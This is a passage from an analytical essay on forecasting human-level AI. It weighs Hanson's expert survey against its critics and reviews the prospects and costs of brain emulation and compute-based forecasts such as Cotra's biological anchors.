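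Hanson, however, has tied progress in algorithms to progress in hardware. He noticed that the two had improved at roughly comparable rates, although large companies make computer chips and small groups of researchers write most algorithms. On one production-planning problem, for example, computers became about 43 million times faster over fifteen years, with faster processors accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The explanation he favoured was that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but cannot try most of them until they have better hardware. If he is right, another 10^53-fold increase in computation would bring an enormous number of new algorithms with it, and any argument that treats the two kinds of progress as independent fails.

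The blogger Peter McCluskey, in *AGI Timelines*, thought it less than 50% likely that Hanson was right about hardware. *The Age of Em* cites a 2013 report by Katja Grace in support, but McCluskey notes that the report does not discuss whether better hardware causes better algorithms. Some third factor might drive both, so other sceptics can still argue that ideas are the bottleneck. Hanson could not argue this without giving up his own explanation, and with it one of his arguments against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

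AI researchers seem to think hardware matters a great deal. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked them to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen over a past period by a factor of 5 instead of the actual 20. The median respondent thought AI would have made 60% less progress, compared with 50% less if algorithms had improved half as much. These are guesses about hypothetical histories that respondents could not easily check, so they add only modest support to Xu and Shulman's side.

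### Does more research bring faster progress?

Scott Alexander made a similar objection in *Book Review* without any calculation about computers. Even if AI had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance in twenty years, he expected progress to speed up because the economy would be larger, supporting technologies would be better, and AI research would get more money.

Hanson's book says that increases in research funding usually bring much less than proportionate increases in progress, and cites a 2011 paper by Alston and colleagues. Alexander looked the paper up and found that it related agricultural productivity to government funding of agricultural research, and did not extend the result to other fields or to private funding. He said that studies usually find a much larger effect from private research money than from public money. He thought a single citation about farming was very weak support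 for such a surprising claim about AI.

McCluskey partly defended Hanson. Hanson's book discusses research funding in three places, and Alexander had quoted the only one that omits a second source, a 2004 paper by Ulku. That paper covers total research spending in 30 countries, while the paper Alexander cited in reply covers 16. Ulku found that more research was associated with more innovation, but found no evidence that innovation rises in proportion to research. McCluskey could not determine whether the two papers disagreed, but thought Alexander's source was probably consistent with the milder claim that returns are less than proportionate.

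That claim does not justify expecting a constant pace. If ten times the research effort brings only four times the progress, progress is still four times faster. The pace stays constant only if returns diminish fast enough to cancel the growth in effort. According to McCluskey, Hanson went further and predicted that AI progress would slow relative to the economy, because hardware would improve more slowly. McCluskey doubted this, and thought academic papers on research spending could do little to settle it.

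The 2022 AI Impacts survey gives a rough idea of how strongly returns diminish in AI itself. The median respondent thought that half as much funding over the previous decade would have meant 35% less progress, and half as much research effort would have meant 25% less. If the relationship were a simple power law, progress would rise as funding to the power 0.62 and as research effort to the power 0.42. Tenfold funding would then bring about four times the progress, and tenfold effort about two and a half times. Hanson is right that the returns are less than proportionate, but Alexander's objection still holds because the returns are large enough for a growing field to speed up.

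### Uneven standards

Alexander's complaint that Hanson had asked no neuroscientists was part of a wider charge that Hanson made "isolated demands for rigor", meaning that he was strict only with evidence he disliked. The 2016 survey strengthens this complaint. Hanson could object to surveys that ask for a date, but 107 people had now answered a question very close to his own, and their median was a tenth of his.

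McCluskey thought Hanson had a legitimate reason for his choice. Forecasters make large errors when they ignore the outside view, and Hanson's question was an attempt to get one from people who knew the field. But careful sampling is one of the main things separating science from wishful thinking. McCluskey went back to the forecasting experts Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver to see whether the outside view or careful sampling mattered more, and decided he had been asking the wrong question. Neither expert promised success to people who rely only on rigorous surveys or only on the outside view. He thought both approaches were worth having, and a third would be better still.

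McCluskey also found the complaint a little selective. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concentrated on a much faster transition from human-level AI to superintelligence than his own survey of experts suggested, and McCluskey could find no similar objection from Alexander.

Hanson replied to the review in *Alexander on Age of Em*, but he defended the value of the em civilisation and did not answer the criticism of his survey. He said he was claiming expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change, and less on how likely that was. This emphasis is reasonable for the book, but it leaves the forecast with less support than the scenario built on it.

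McCluskey gave Hanson perhaps a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of conventional AI, even granting his assumptions about brain emulations.

### When one subfield makes others obsolete

Hanson used the median subfield because he thought a broadly capable machine would need human-level ability in most subfields. McCluskey noticed that "subfield" can mean either a set of tasks, such as vision or language, or a strategy for building intelligence. A machine that lacks one of the sets of tasks has a real gap, so the median is a sensible measure for subfields of this kind, and the slowest ones may matter even more. But most strategies can fail without doing any harm, because only one has to work.

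His example was genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection. By 2016 they looked fairly obsolete beside neural networks, which did better on larger problems. A specialist in genetic algorithms might truthfully have reported 5% progress in twenty years, but that figure would have been irrelevant to the date of human-level AI.

Hanson's rule was that people should judge a subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. This guards against hindsight, but it also keeps dead ends in the sample. McCluskey accepted that some changes in how researchers divide up AI are fads, but thought others reflect what the field has learned. Hanson's list includes both tasks, such as grasping, and subfields closer to strategies, such as constraint reasoning. Since the answers were fairly similar for both kinds, McCluskey thought the median might still be somewhat informative.

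### Language, analogy and grasping since 2012

Enough time has passed to compare some of the answers with what happened. If progress continued at a constant pace, Hanson's figures imply how far each subfield should have come by 2026, starting from twenty years before the expert answered.

| Subfield | Answer | Implied position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language (Claire Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 33% |
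| Language (Henry Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 15% |
| Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 8.5% |
| Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | Under 1.6% |

The extrapolation fails most clearly for language. In 2014 Peter Norvig said deeper question answering still had far to go. Language models now answer difficult questions in most academic subjects, write essays and computer programs, and translate between many languages. They still make mistakes that a careful person would not, but it is very hard to argue that language processing is only 15% or even 33% of the way to human level. Kautz had told Hanson that progress had accelerated noticeably in the previous five years. This proved more useful than the percentage he gave, but Hanson's division does not account for it.

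The history of language processing also supports McCluskey's point about strategies. Researchers used to build separate systems for translation, summarising and answering questions. Large neural networks trained on text then took over all of these tasks, so it no longer mattered how fast the older approaches were improving.

Analogical reasoning is harder to score. The same networks can complete many analogies, although they learned mainly by predicting text, not from work on analogy. But completing a given analogy is different from noticing a useful one unprompted, and researchers have no agreed scale from no ability to human ability. The extrapolated 8.5% looks too low, but nobody can say by how much. Every answer in Hanson's survey has this weakness to some degree, because each expert had to use their own scale.

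A defender of Hanson could say that these successes show how badly people had understood the goal. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, argues that each solved challenge, from image recognition to the bar exam, enlarges researchers' idea of what human-level AI involves, so the goal appears to move further away. If human-level AI requires more than Cardie or Mitchell supposed, a machine could do everything they had in mind and still be far from it. This defence supports Hanson's conclusion but undermines his method, because experts who don't know how far there is to go can't say what fraction of the distance has been covered.

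Grasping supports Hanson best of the three. Machine learning has helped robots pick up objects they have not handled before, and some warehouses use them for this. But lifting an item out of a bin is a small part of what human hands do, and robots have advanced much more slowly than language models. Dollar's figure was probably too low, and he did report acceleration, but he was right that his subfield had an unusually long way to go. Slow progress in grasping delays human-level AI if the definition requires machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people, but not if it covers only mental work.

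## How far off is the emulation of a human brain?

Hanson's forecast depends on slow progress in conventional AI and on emulation becoming practical within about a century. In the ten years since his book, mapping a brain has become much cheaper, and computers can now run crude models with as many neurons as a human brain. Models of how neurons behave, and especially of how they learn, have improved much less.

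### Recording, mapping and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three tasks: recording the activity of neurons in living brains, mapping the wiring in dead brains, and building a working model that fits both. Researchers need both kinds of data because two neurons with similar connections can respond quite differently to the same input. The table shows their progress with five animals by 2025 and 2026.

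| Animal | Neurons | Activity recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Best working models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half the neurons | About ten complete maps | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80% of the brain, but slowly | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | Some eye and swimming reflexes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete for one female brain and one male brain and nerve cord | Feeding and grooming |
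| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million neurons | 1 mm³, or 0.2% | Parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny areas, in patients | 1 mm³, or under a millionth | All neurons, very simplified, with guessed wiring |

The human model in the last column was a useful test of computers, but it had very little to do with any particular brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. Schons explains that the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

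Recording neural activity is the task with the worst prospects in large animals. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. The recordings that cover the most neurons use calcium imaging, in which a protein inside each neuron glows when the neuron is active. The microscope typically takes one to thirty images a second, so it misses many of the separate signals that neurons send. Electrodes are fast enough to detect these signals, but each one damages tissue when inserted and records only nearby cells.

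Schons assumes that a complete recording would need 200 measurements per neuron per second, or about 17 trillion per second for a human brain. The best optical recordings cover a million neurons about 20 times a second, or about 20 million measurements per second, which is nearly a million times too few. More money alone won't close this gap, because light scatters in deep tissue and a living brain tolerates only a limited amount of hardware.

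Mapping has no such limit. Technicians can slice dead tissue as finely as they like, image it for years, and buy more microscopes to finish sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect researchers to map the wiring of large brains before they can record the activity of more than a small share of the neurons. They plan to collect both kinds of data from the same worms, fish and flies, learn how structure determines activity, and use the resulting rules to infer the activity that nobody can record in a mouse or a human. Human emulation depends on this approach, which Schons calls speculative.

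### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

Researchers published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986 and still have not emulated the animal. Critics often bring this up, since 300 neurons ought to be easy to emulate. Schons replies that researchers lacked activity data, which is unusually hard to get from worms. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice the head's own width every second, and its body bends so much that software loses track of which neuron is which. The best recordings cover about half the neurons when the worm is held still and less than a third when it moves freely.

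This explains much of the delay, but experiments on the worm have exposed a difficulty that better tracking won't solve. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Randi and colleagues, who switched on worm neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals, called neuropeptides, that drift to cells they do not touch. The worm's genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, and no worm simulation includes them.

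The two main approaches to modelling the worm both lack enough data. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons in physical detail and places them in a simulated body. Its builders had direct electrical recordings to check only five representative neurons, so they estimated the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The simulated worm does little besides move towards a chemical in realistic zigzags.

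Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks to predict recorded activity without modelling the biology. With data from 284 worms, their networks could predict roughly 20 steps ahead, each about 0.7 seconds long. Each doubling of the data cut the error of one kind of network by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because the networks reproduce the worm's activity without using the mechanisms that cause it.

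### The virtual flies of 2026

The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024 a team led by Philip Shiu modeled the adult fly's brain, using the same simple rule for all of its roughly 140,000 neurons: a neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The team set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in patterns that matched those of real flies reasonably well. This was impressive for a model with so little tuning, although the team silenced most of the brain to keep it from interfering.

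In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted attention with a video of a virtual fly walking to food, cleaning itself and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported this claim and the company's plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon Systems' much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that the team, which included Shiu, joined his existing brain model to an existing simulated body.

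Separate software, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, moves the legs. A handful of the brain model's neurons signal this software to turn, speed up or groom, whereas a real fly sends commands to its body through more than a thousand neurons. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body. The model also receives visual input, which Eon Systems calls somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences behaviour. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. The company says its results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

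A second wave of virtual flies followed in September, after researchers released a new wiring map. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries commands from the brain to the body. The map took about four years to make and contains more than 300 million synapses, according to The New Indian Express's *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. Because it includes the nerve cord, modellers can connect a simulated brain to a simulated body much as the two are connected in a real fly.

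Hobbyists soon posted videos of the fly's brain playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscience writer Mineault (2026) examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly in the best-known video had learned one track of the music game Beat Saber but could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Some other projects trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, and such a program can learn the game whatever the wiring is.

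Mineault also lists what a wiring map leaves out. It shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily the receiving neuron fires. Shiu's model worked despite these gaps partly because a fly's behavior depends mostly on its wiring, which varies little from one fly to the next. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on what the individual has learned. A complete emulation of a fly would therefore be weaker evidence about human emulation than it might seem, even though both brains are described in terms of neurons and synapses.

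### Why learning is the hardest part

Most existing brain models have fixed connections, but those in a living brain change constantly and at several speeds. A busy synapse may strengthen or weaken for a fraction of a second. Changes lasting hours or longer store what the animal has just learned. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The slower changes involve more of the cell's molecular machinery, including the genes it switches on and the proteins it makes. Neuroscientists also understand the rules of these slower changes less well.

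An emulation with fixed connections might behave normally for seconds or minutes, because ongoing brain activity can hold information briefly. A fixed copy of a contract lawyer could perhaps answer a question about law she already knew, but she would not remember a client from one day to the next. Her employer could restart her every morning from the same saved state and brief her again, which might be enough for a few very short tasks. She could not be one of the workers Hanson describes, whose careers last about a century of subjective time.

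Scanning cannot supply the missing rules for how synapses change with experience, because it destroys the tissue and so captures each synapse only once. Researchers need to see the same synapse in fine detail before and after an experience, and no current method can do this across a living brain. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to observe, but they don't sleep, and they don't receive the hormones or natural signals that affect learning in an animal.

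Approximate rules may not be good enough, because learning seems more sensitive to small chemical changes than moment-to-moment thinking is. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, can stop people forming new memories while leaving them able to hold a conversation, and lack of sleep also harms memory badly. People who have lost a fair amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules could therefore pass an interview on its first day but become confused, or a rather different person, over the following months.

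Such errors would also take a long time to find. To check a year of learning, engineers would have to run the em through a year of subjective time. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, that would take 120 years.

Schons says that any real emulation must have plasticity, accurate wiring, accurate activity, hormones and similar signals, and some of the brain's cells other than neurons. No existing model has all of these. The 2025 report he co-wrote covers plasticity only briefly, so the published forecasts rest on much better evidence about mapping than about learning, although learning matters more to an employer.

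### What a brain map costs

Wellcome, a British research charity, studied in 2023 what it would take to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. Its report, *Scaling up connectomics*, recommends the project as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. The main obstacle it identifies is proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons. With the technology of the time, proofreading might have taken 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit working on cheaper methods, used Wellcome's figures to break down the cost.

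| Stage | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

E11 Bio puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total. On these figures, its share is about 95% at the top of the range and 86% at the bottom, so a large saving has to come from proofreading either way.

Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He bases this on three advances. Expansion microscopy uses a polymer to swell the tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can show details that used to require electron microscopes. E11 Bio has developed protein "barcodes" that give neurons different colours, making them easier to tell apart. Google's PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons, rejects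 implausible shapes and reduces human proofreading about eightyfold.

An eightyfold reduction would cut Wellcome's proofreading bill to between $90 million and $260 million. Electron microscopy would still cost $200–300 million, so reaching $100 million would also require switching to light microscopes. The $100 million figure is E11 Bio's own target, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, and nobody has tested the method on anything close to a whole mouse brain. Later in his essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and further ones tens of millions. The US National Institutes of Health programme has a more cautious schedule, aiming to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for scanning a complete one by 2033.

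*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives volumes of about 500 mm³ for a mouse brain and 1,200,000 mm³ for a human brain, which is 2,400 times as large. Wellcome's plan for a mouse brain called for 20 electron microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years. At the same rate, a human brain would take 240,000 microscope-years, so finishing in ten years would require 24,000 electron microscopes running continuously.

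Light microscopes could eventually do better. In one demonstration of expansion microscopy, researchers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours, in nearly as much detail as an electron microscope would show. At that rate, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Newer designs collect data 56 times as fast, so about 16,000 of them could finish in a year. At roughly $250,000 each, they would cost about $4 billion. But these faster microscopes do not yet resolve fine enough detail, so the estimate assumes that somebody will combine their speed with the sharper images of the slower ones.

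Scanning a brain would also involve large costs beyond the microscopes. Technicians would have to cut the brain into over a million one-cubic-millimetre blocks and treat each one chemically. If the model has to include the receptor proteins at each synapse, they may have to stain and image every block several times, at several times the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than two thousand times as much as images of a mouse brain. If researchers discovered afterwards that they had left out an important molecule, they would have to start again with another brain.

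Schons uses a simpler method and gets a higher total. He multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for later ones, at today's equipment prices. Yet he forecasts that the first human emulation, including the connectome, will cost only tens of billions. The two figures are consistent only if costs fall severalfold before the project starts.

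The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen about 165-fold in four decades, from about $16,500 in today's money for the first worm connectome to around $100 in recent projects on small animals. But proofreading a rodent neuron still costs about $1,000, because rodent neurons are much larger and have more branches. Schons calculates that mapping a human connectome for about a billion dollars would require a price of one cent per neuron, 100,000 times less than the rodent price. Automation can cut costs suddenly, as PATHFINDER did, so the past trend may be too pessimistic, but a billion-dollar human connectome is still very far away.

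### Sandberg's model of the arrival date

The best-known attempt to calculate a date is Sandberg's 2014 working paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. Its model drew uncertain inputs at random to generate 100,000 possible futures, and the median date was 2064. Some later papers wrongly credit this date to the roadmap Sandberg wrote with Bostrom in 2008.

Each run starts by picking the level of detail that an emulation needs. Sandberg centred this on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, but allowed for coarser and finer models. This level determines the computing power required, *C*. The program then picks a budget for computers, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. It also picks a curve for computing power per dollar, *M*(*t*), from a set fitted to historical data. The hardware becomes available in the first year when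 *M*(*t*) × *B* reaches *C*.

For scanning, Sandberg assumed that large-scale work would start at some point in the following 30 years and would then take about a decade, which he thought comparable to the Human Genome Project. Neuroscience starts at the same time as scanning but has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because nobody knows how hard it will be to turn a scan into a running model. Emulation needs all three, so the last to arrive sets the date:

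*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience))

This rule produces later dates than a forecast for any one technology. If three technologies were independent and each had a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all three by then would be 12.5%. In Sandberg's model, scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, so they tend to be early or late together, which makes the delay somewhat smaller.

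In the runs that succeeded, half of the emulations came before 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These dates leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became good enough. If those runs are included, the chance of emulation is 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080.

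Runs of Sandberg's model fail because he fitted the computing data with S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off, so the cost of computing never falls below a fixed floor. Hanson had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, but he objected strongly to this floor when an earlier version came out. He could accept that costs would fall more slowly, but he found it very implausible that they would soon stop falling for good, at a level where growing a human brain remained cheaper than running an artificial one. He also complained that the money available for a project never grew, as if economic growth had ended.

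The version Hanson criticised had a median of 2059. Sandberg later switched to a different set of computing data and also tried a plain exponential curve with no floor.

| Computing data and curve | Median | Middle half | Runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version: Nordhaus data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Main result: Koh and Magee data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
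| Exponential, no floor | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The earlier version had the earliest median but the worst overall odds, since only about a quarter of all its runs had produced an emulation by 2059. Without the floor, every run eventually succeeds, as Hanson wanted, but the median is half a century later. This is because an exponential curve follows the long-run average and misses the faster improvement after 2000, so computers take longer to become powerful enough.

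The exponential version's median is almost exactly the date Hanson gave in 2016, but the match is weak support for his forecast because choosing between two curves that both fit the past reasonably well moved the result by 51 years. Sandberg warned that the model largely combines his own guesses and that readers should be very skeptical of its predictions.

Events since 2014 have made some of those guesses look wrong. Large-scale scanning could have started in any of thirty years, and twelve of them have passed without a project to scan a human brain. If the start is equally likely in any of the remaining years, its average date moves from 2029 to 2035. Sandberg also put no budget limit on scanning, which helps to explain why it was so rarely the last part to be ready. A decade now seems optimistic for a job of 240,000 microscope-years. If simple model neurons are enough, computers are closer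 to being ready than he expected. Scanning and neuroscience should therefore probably be last more often than in his model, and hardware less often.

Which technology comes last also affects how soon ems become cheap. If hardware is last in Sandberg's model, the computer for the first em costs between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg thought ems would begin to compete with human workers at roughly $1 million, so only the cheapest first ems would be close to competitive. If neuroscience is last, computers may have been improving for decades by then, and the first successful em could be cheap enough to copy widely from the start. Sandberg thought such a breakthrough might also come with little warning, after a long period of little apparent progress.

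### Do engineers succeed by copying nature?

Scott Alexander objected more generally that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. Aircraft, the usual example, have fixed wings and engines, and their designers never had to reproduce feathers or flight muscles. Schons compares language models with brains in the same way.

A defender of emulation can reply that copying used to fail because nobody could see the original in enough detail. Researchers can now map every synapse in a fly, and the price of mapping each neuron has fallen more than a hundredfold.

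The reply works better for mapping than for modelling. Aircraft designers could leave out feathers because they understood lift, but modellers who do not understand how a brain works cannot tell which details they can leave out. The worm's neuropeptides show that an omitted detail can matter. Zanichelli and colleagues regard choosing which details to include as one of the field's main unsolved problems. Cheap maps will help, because modellers can add details one at a time to models of small animals and see whether the models improve.

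Alexander's objection is also weaker when the purpose is to preserve a particular person, because only a copy will do. An employer usually wants the work done and doesn't mind how the machine does it. Hanson's era depends on employers, so the objection still applies to his forecast.

### Dates from the people doing the work

Specialists are more confident about small brains than about human ones. Schons expects a well-tested emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, though it might take ten years longer and cost ten times as much. His late-2040s date for a human emulation also depends on the fly or fish emulation succeeding. His margin of error is 20 to 50 years, so a human emulation could come as late as the 2090s.

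In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a non-profit research centre in Seattle, gave the same three to eight years for fish and flies and said human emulation was likely a few decades away. The institute was describing the 2025 report, which one of the institute's researchers, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote, so this is not an independent estimate.

Sandberg's median of 2064 and the Metaculus median of 2073 both fall within Schons's range. All of these dates are earlier than 2116, so Hanson was, if anything, more cautious about emulation itself than the specialists. The dates are for a first emulation, which Schons expects to be generic, so an em with one lawyer's skills and memories would have to come later.

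The forecasts assume that the work will be funded. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons doubts that AI will speed up their work much, because chemistry limits how fast tissue can be stained and expanded. He forecasts an emulation of a fly or a fish between about 2029 and 2034. If by then no simulated animal learns as the real one does, his dates for mice and humans will have to move later too.

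## Does the brain's computing power tell us when AI will match it?

Forecasters can use the brain to estimate when machine intelligence will arrive, even if nobody ever scans one. The brain shows that some finite amount of computation is enough for human-level thought, so forecasters can estimate that amount and ask when AI developers will be able to afford it. This method applies to conventional AI, which requires much less computing power than emulation does.

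An emulation has to reproduce what the brain's cells do, whereas conventional AI only has to do the same jobs, by any method. Schons's figure of 10^19 FLOP/s is for the simplest possible model neurons, and Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap puts a detailed electrical model at about 10^22. The usual estimate for matching the brain's abilities is about 10^15, which is 10,000 times less than Schons's figure. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, it takes 33 years to fall by a factor of 10,000.

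Emulation and conventional AI also need computation at different stages. An em retains what the scanned person had learned, so its owner pays mainly to run it. Conventional AI starts with no knowledge, so its developers must first pay to train it. An em running at 10^19 FLOP/s would use about 10^24 FLOP in just over a day. A brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s would take thirty years to perform the same amount of computation.

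### From the retina to 10^15 FLOP/s

In a 1997 essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the first careful estimates of the brain's computing power. He reasoned that a robot's vision program would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the human retina. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so he put the whole brain at roughly 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and he was about right. A gaming graphics card released in 2022 for around $1,600 performs nearly 10^14 FLOP/s. But a human-level AI also needs software, and Moravec's calculation did not cover the cost of producing it.

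The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the method. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would reproduce the brain's functions, and that copying a particular person neuron by neuron would take about 10^19. He expected human-level AI in 2029.

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared four ways of making the estimate:

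- Count the signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving between one signal every ten seconds and one a second. If each signal is worth 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.
- Scale up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, as Moravec did with the retina.
- Work from energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and by Landauer's principle that is enough to erase just under 10^22 bits a second.
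- Compare how much information moves around inside a brain and inside a computer. Carlsmith considered this the least developed of the four.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21, which is a million times as much. He also warned that the right software might be very hard to create.

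### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated in a 2020 report when somebody will be able to afford to train a transformative AI. The report assumes that training can produce the necessary software if developers have enough computation. Cotra released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* with a warning that many inputs "aren't pinned down well".

Nobody knows how much is enough, so Cotra used six guesses based on biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

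| Anchor | Computation it counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, on very long tasks | 10% |
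| Evolution | What the brains of all our animal ancestors and their contemporaries performed | 10% |

The remaining 10%, as Epoch AI explains in a summary of the model, covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor starts by multiplying 10^15 FLOP/s by about a billion seconds of childhood and youth, which gives about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this to about 10^28 because she thought machine learning in 2020 used computation much less efficiently than a child's brain does. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied about 10^25 FLOP/s for all the animals alive at one time by roughly a billion years and got about 10^41 FLOP. This is still far below the 10^76 FLOP that Hanson's survey answers implied.

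Most of the weight is on the three horizon anchors, where the horizon is how long a model must work before it finds out whether it did well. The computation needed is roughly

*training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples*

A network that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and learns from 10^15 examples needs about 10^30 FLOP to train if each example lasts one second, and about 10^36 FLOP if each lasts a million seconds (roughly twelve days).

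The rest of the model describes how quickly developers close the gap. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would steadily reduce the computation needed for a given result, by a little over 20% a year. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it came to 1% of the largest economy's output, after which it could grow only as fast as the economy. An anchor's crossing point is the first year in which

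*dollars spent × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP required with that year's algorithms*

Each anchor is a spread of possible values, so the model calculates the probability that developers will have crossed it by a given year. The forecast is the weighted sum of those probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 explanation of the report, gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra usually rounded the median to 2050. The median depended a good deal on her choice of inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists 2090 for her conservative settings and 2040 for her aggressive ones.

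In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, and she now thought that training on short tasks might be enough. AI had also improved surprisingly fast, but she attributed most of the change in her forecast to further thought and discussion.

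### A crossing date worked by hand

A simplified version with one anchor starts from the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes that transformative AI would need 10^35 FLOP with that year's algorithms. Developers would then need a 10^12-fold increase in effective computation, which is the computation used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

Cotra's inputs imply that effective computation would at first grow about 3.6-fold a year, which is 0.556 factors of ten (log₁₀ 3.6). At that rate, developers would need 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years to cover 12 factors of ten, which gives 2042.

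That date is too early, because spending cannot keep growing so fast. Suppose that from 2030 spending grows only with the economy, at 3% a year, while each dollar buys 32% more computation every year and algorithms improve by 30% a year. Effective computation then grows by a factor of 1.03 × 1.32 × 1.30 = 1.77 a year, or about a quarter of an order of magnitude. Developers have covered 5.6 orders of magnitude by 2030, and the remaining 6.4 take them another 26 years. This moves the crossing date to 2056, close to Cotra's median.

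At the slower pace, each tenfold increase in the computation required adds four years. The evolution anchor is seventeen factors of ten above the raw lifetime anchor, which adds nearly seventy years. If effective computation grew tenfold a year, the same increase would add only seventeen years, so the choice of anchor matters much less when growth is fast.

### Is the brain the right yardstick?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that evolution and human engineers use resources so differently that the amount one needed is no guide to how much the other will need. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that no smooth trend in algorithms would capture. If existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, he thought, somebody would probably find better ones first.

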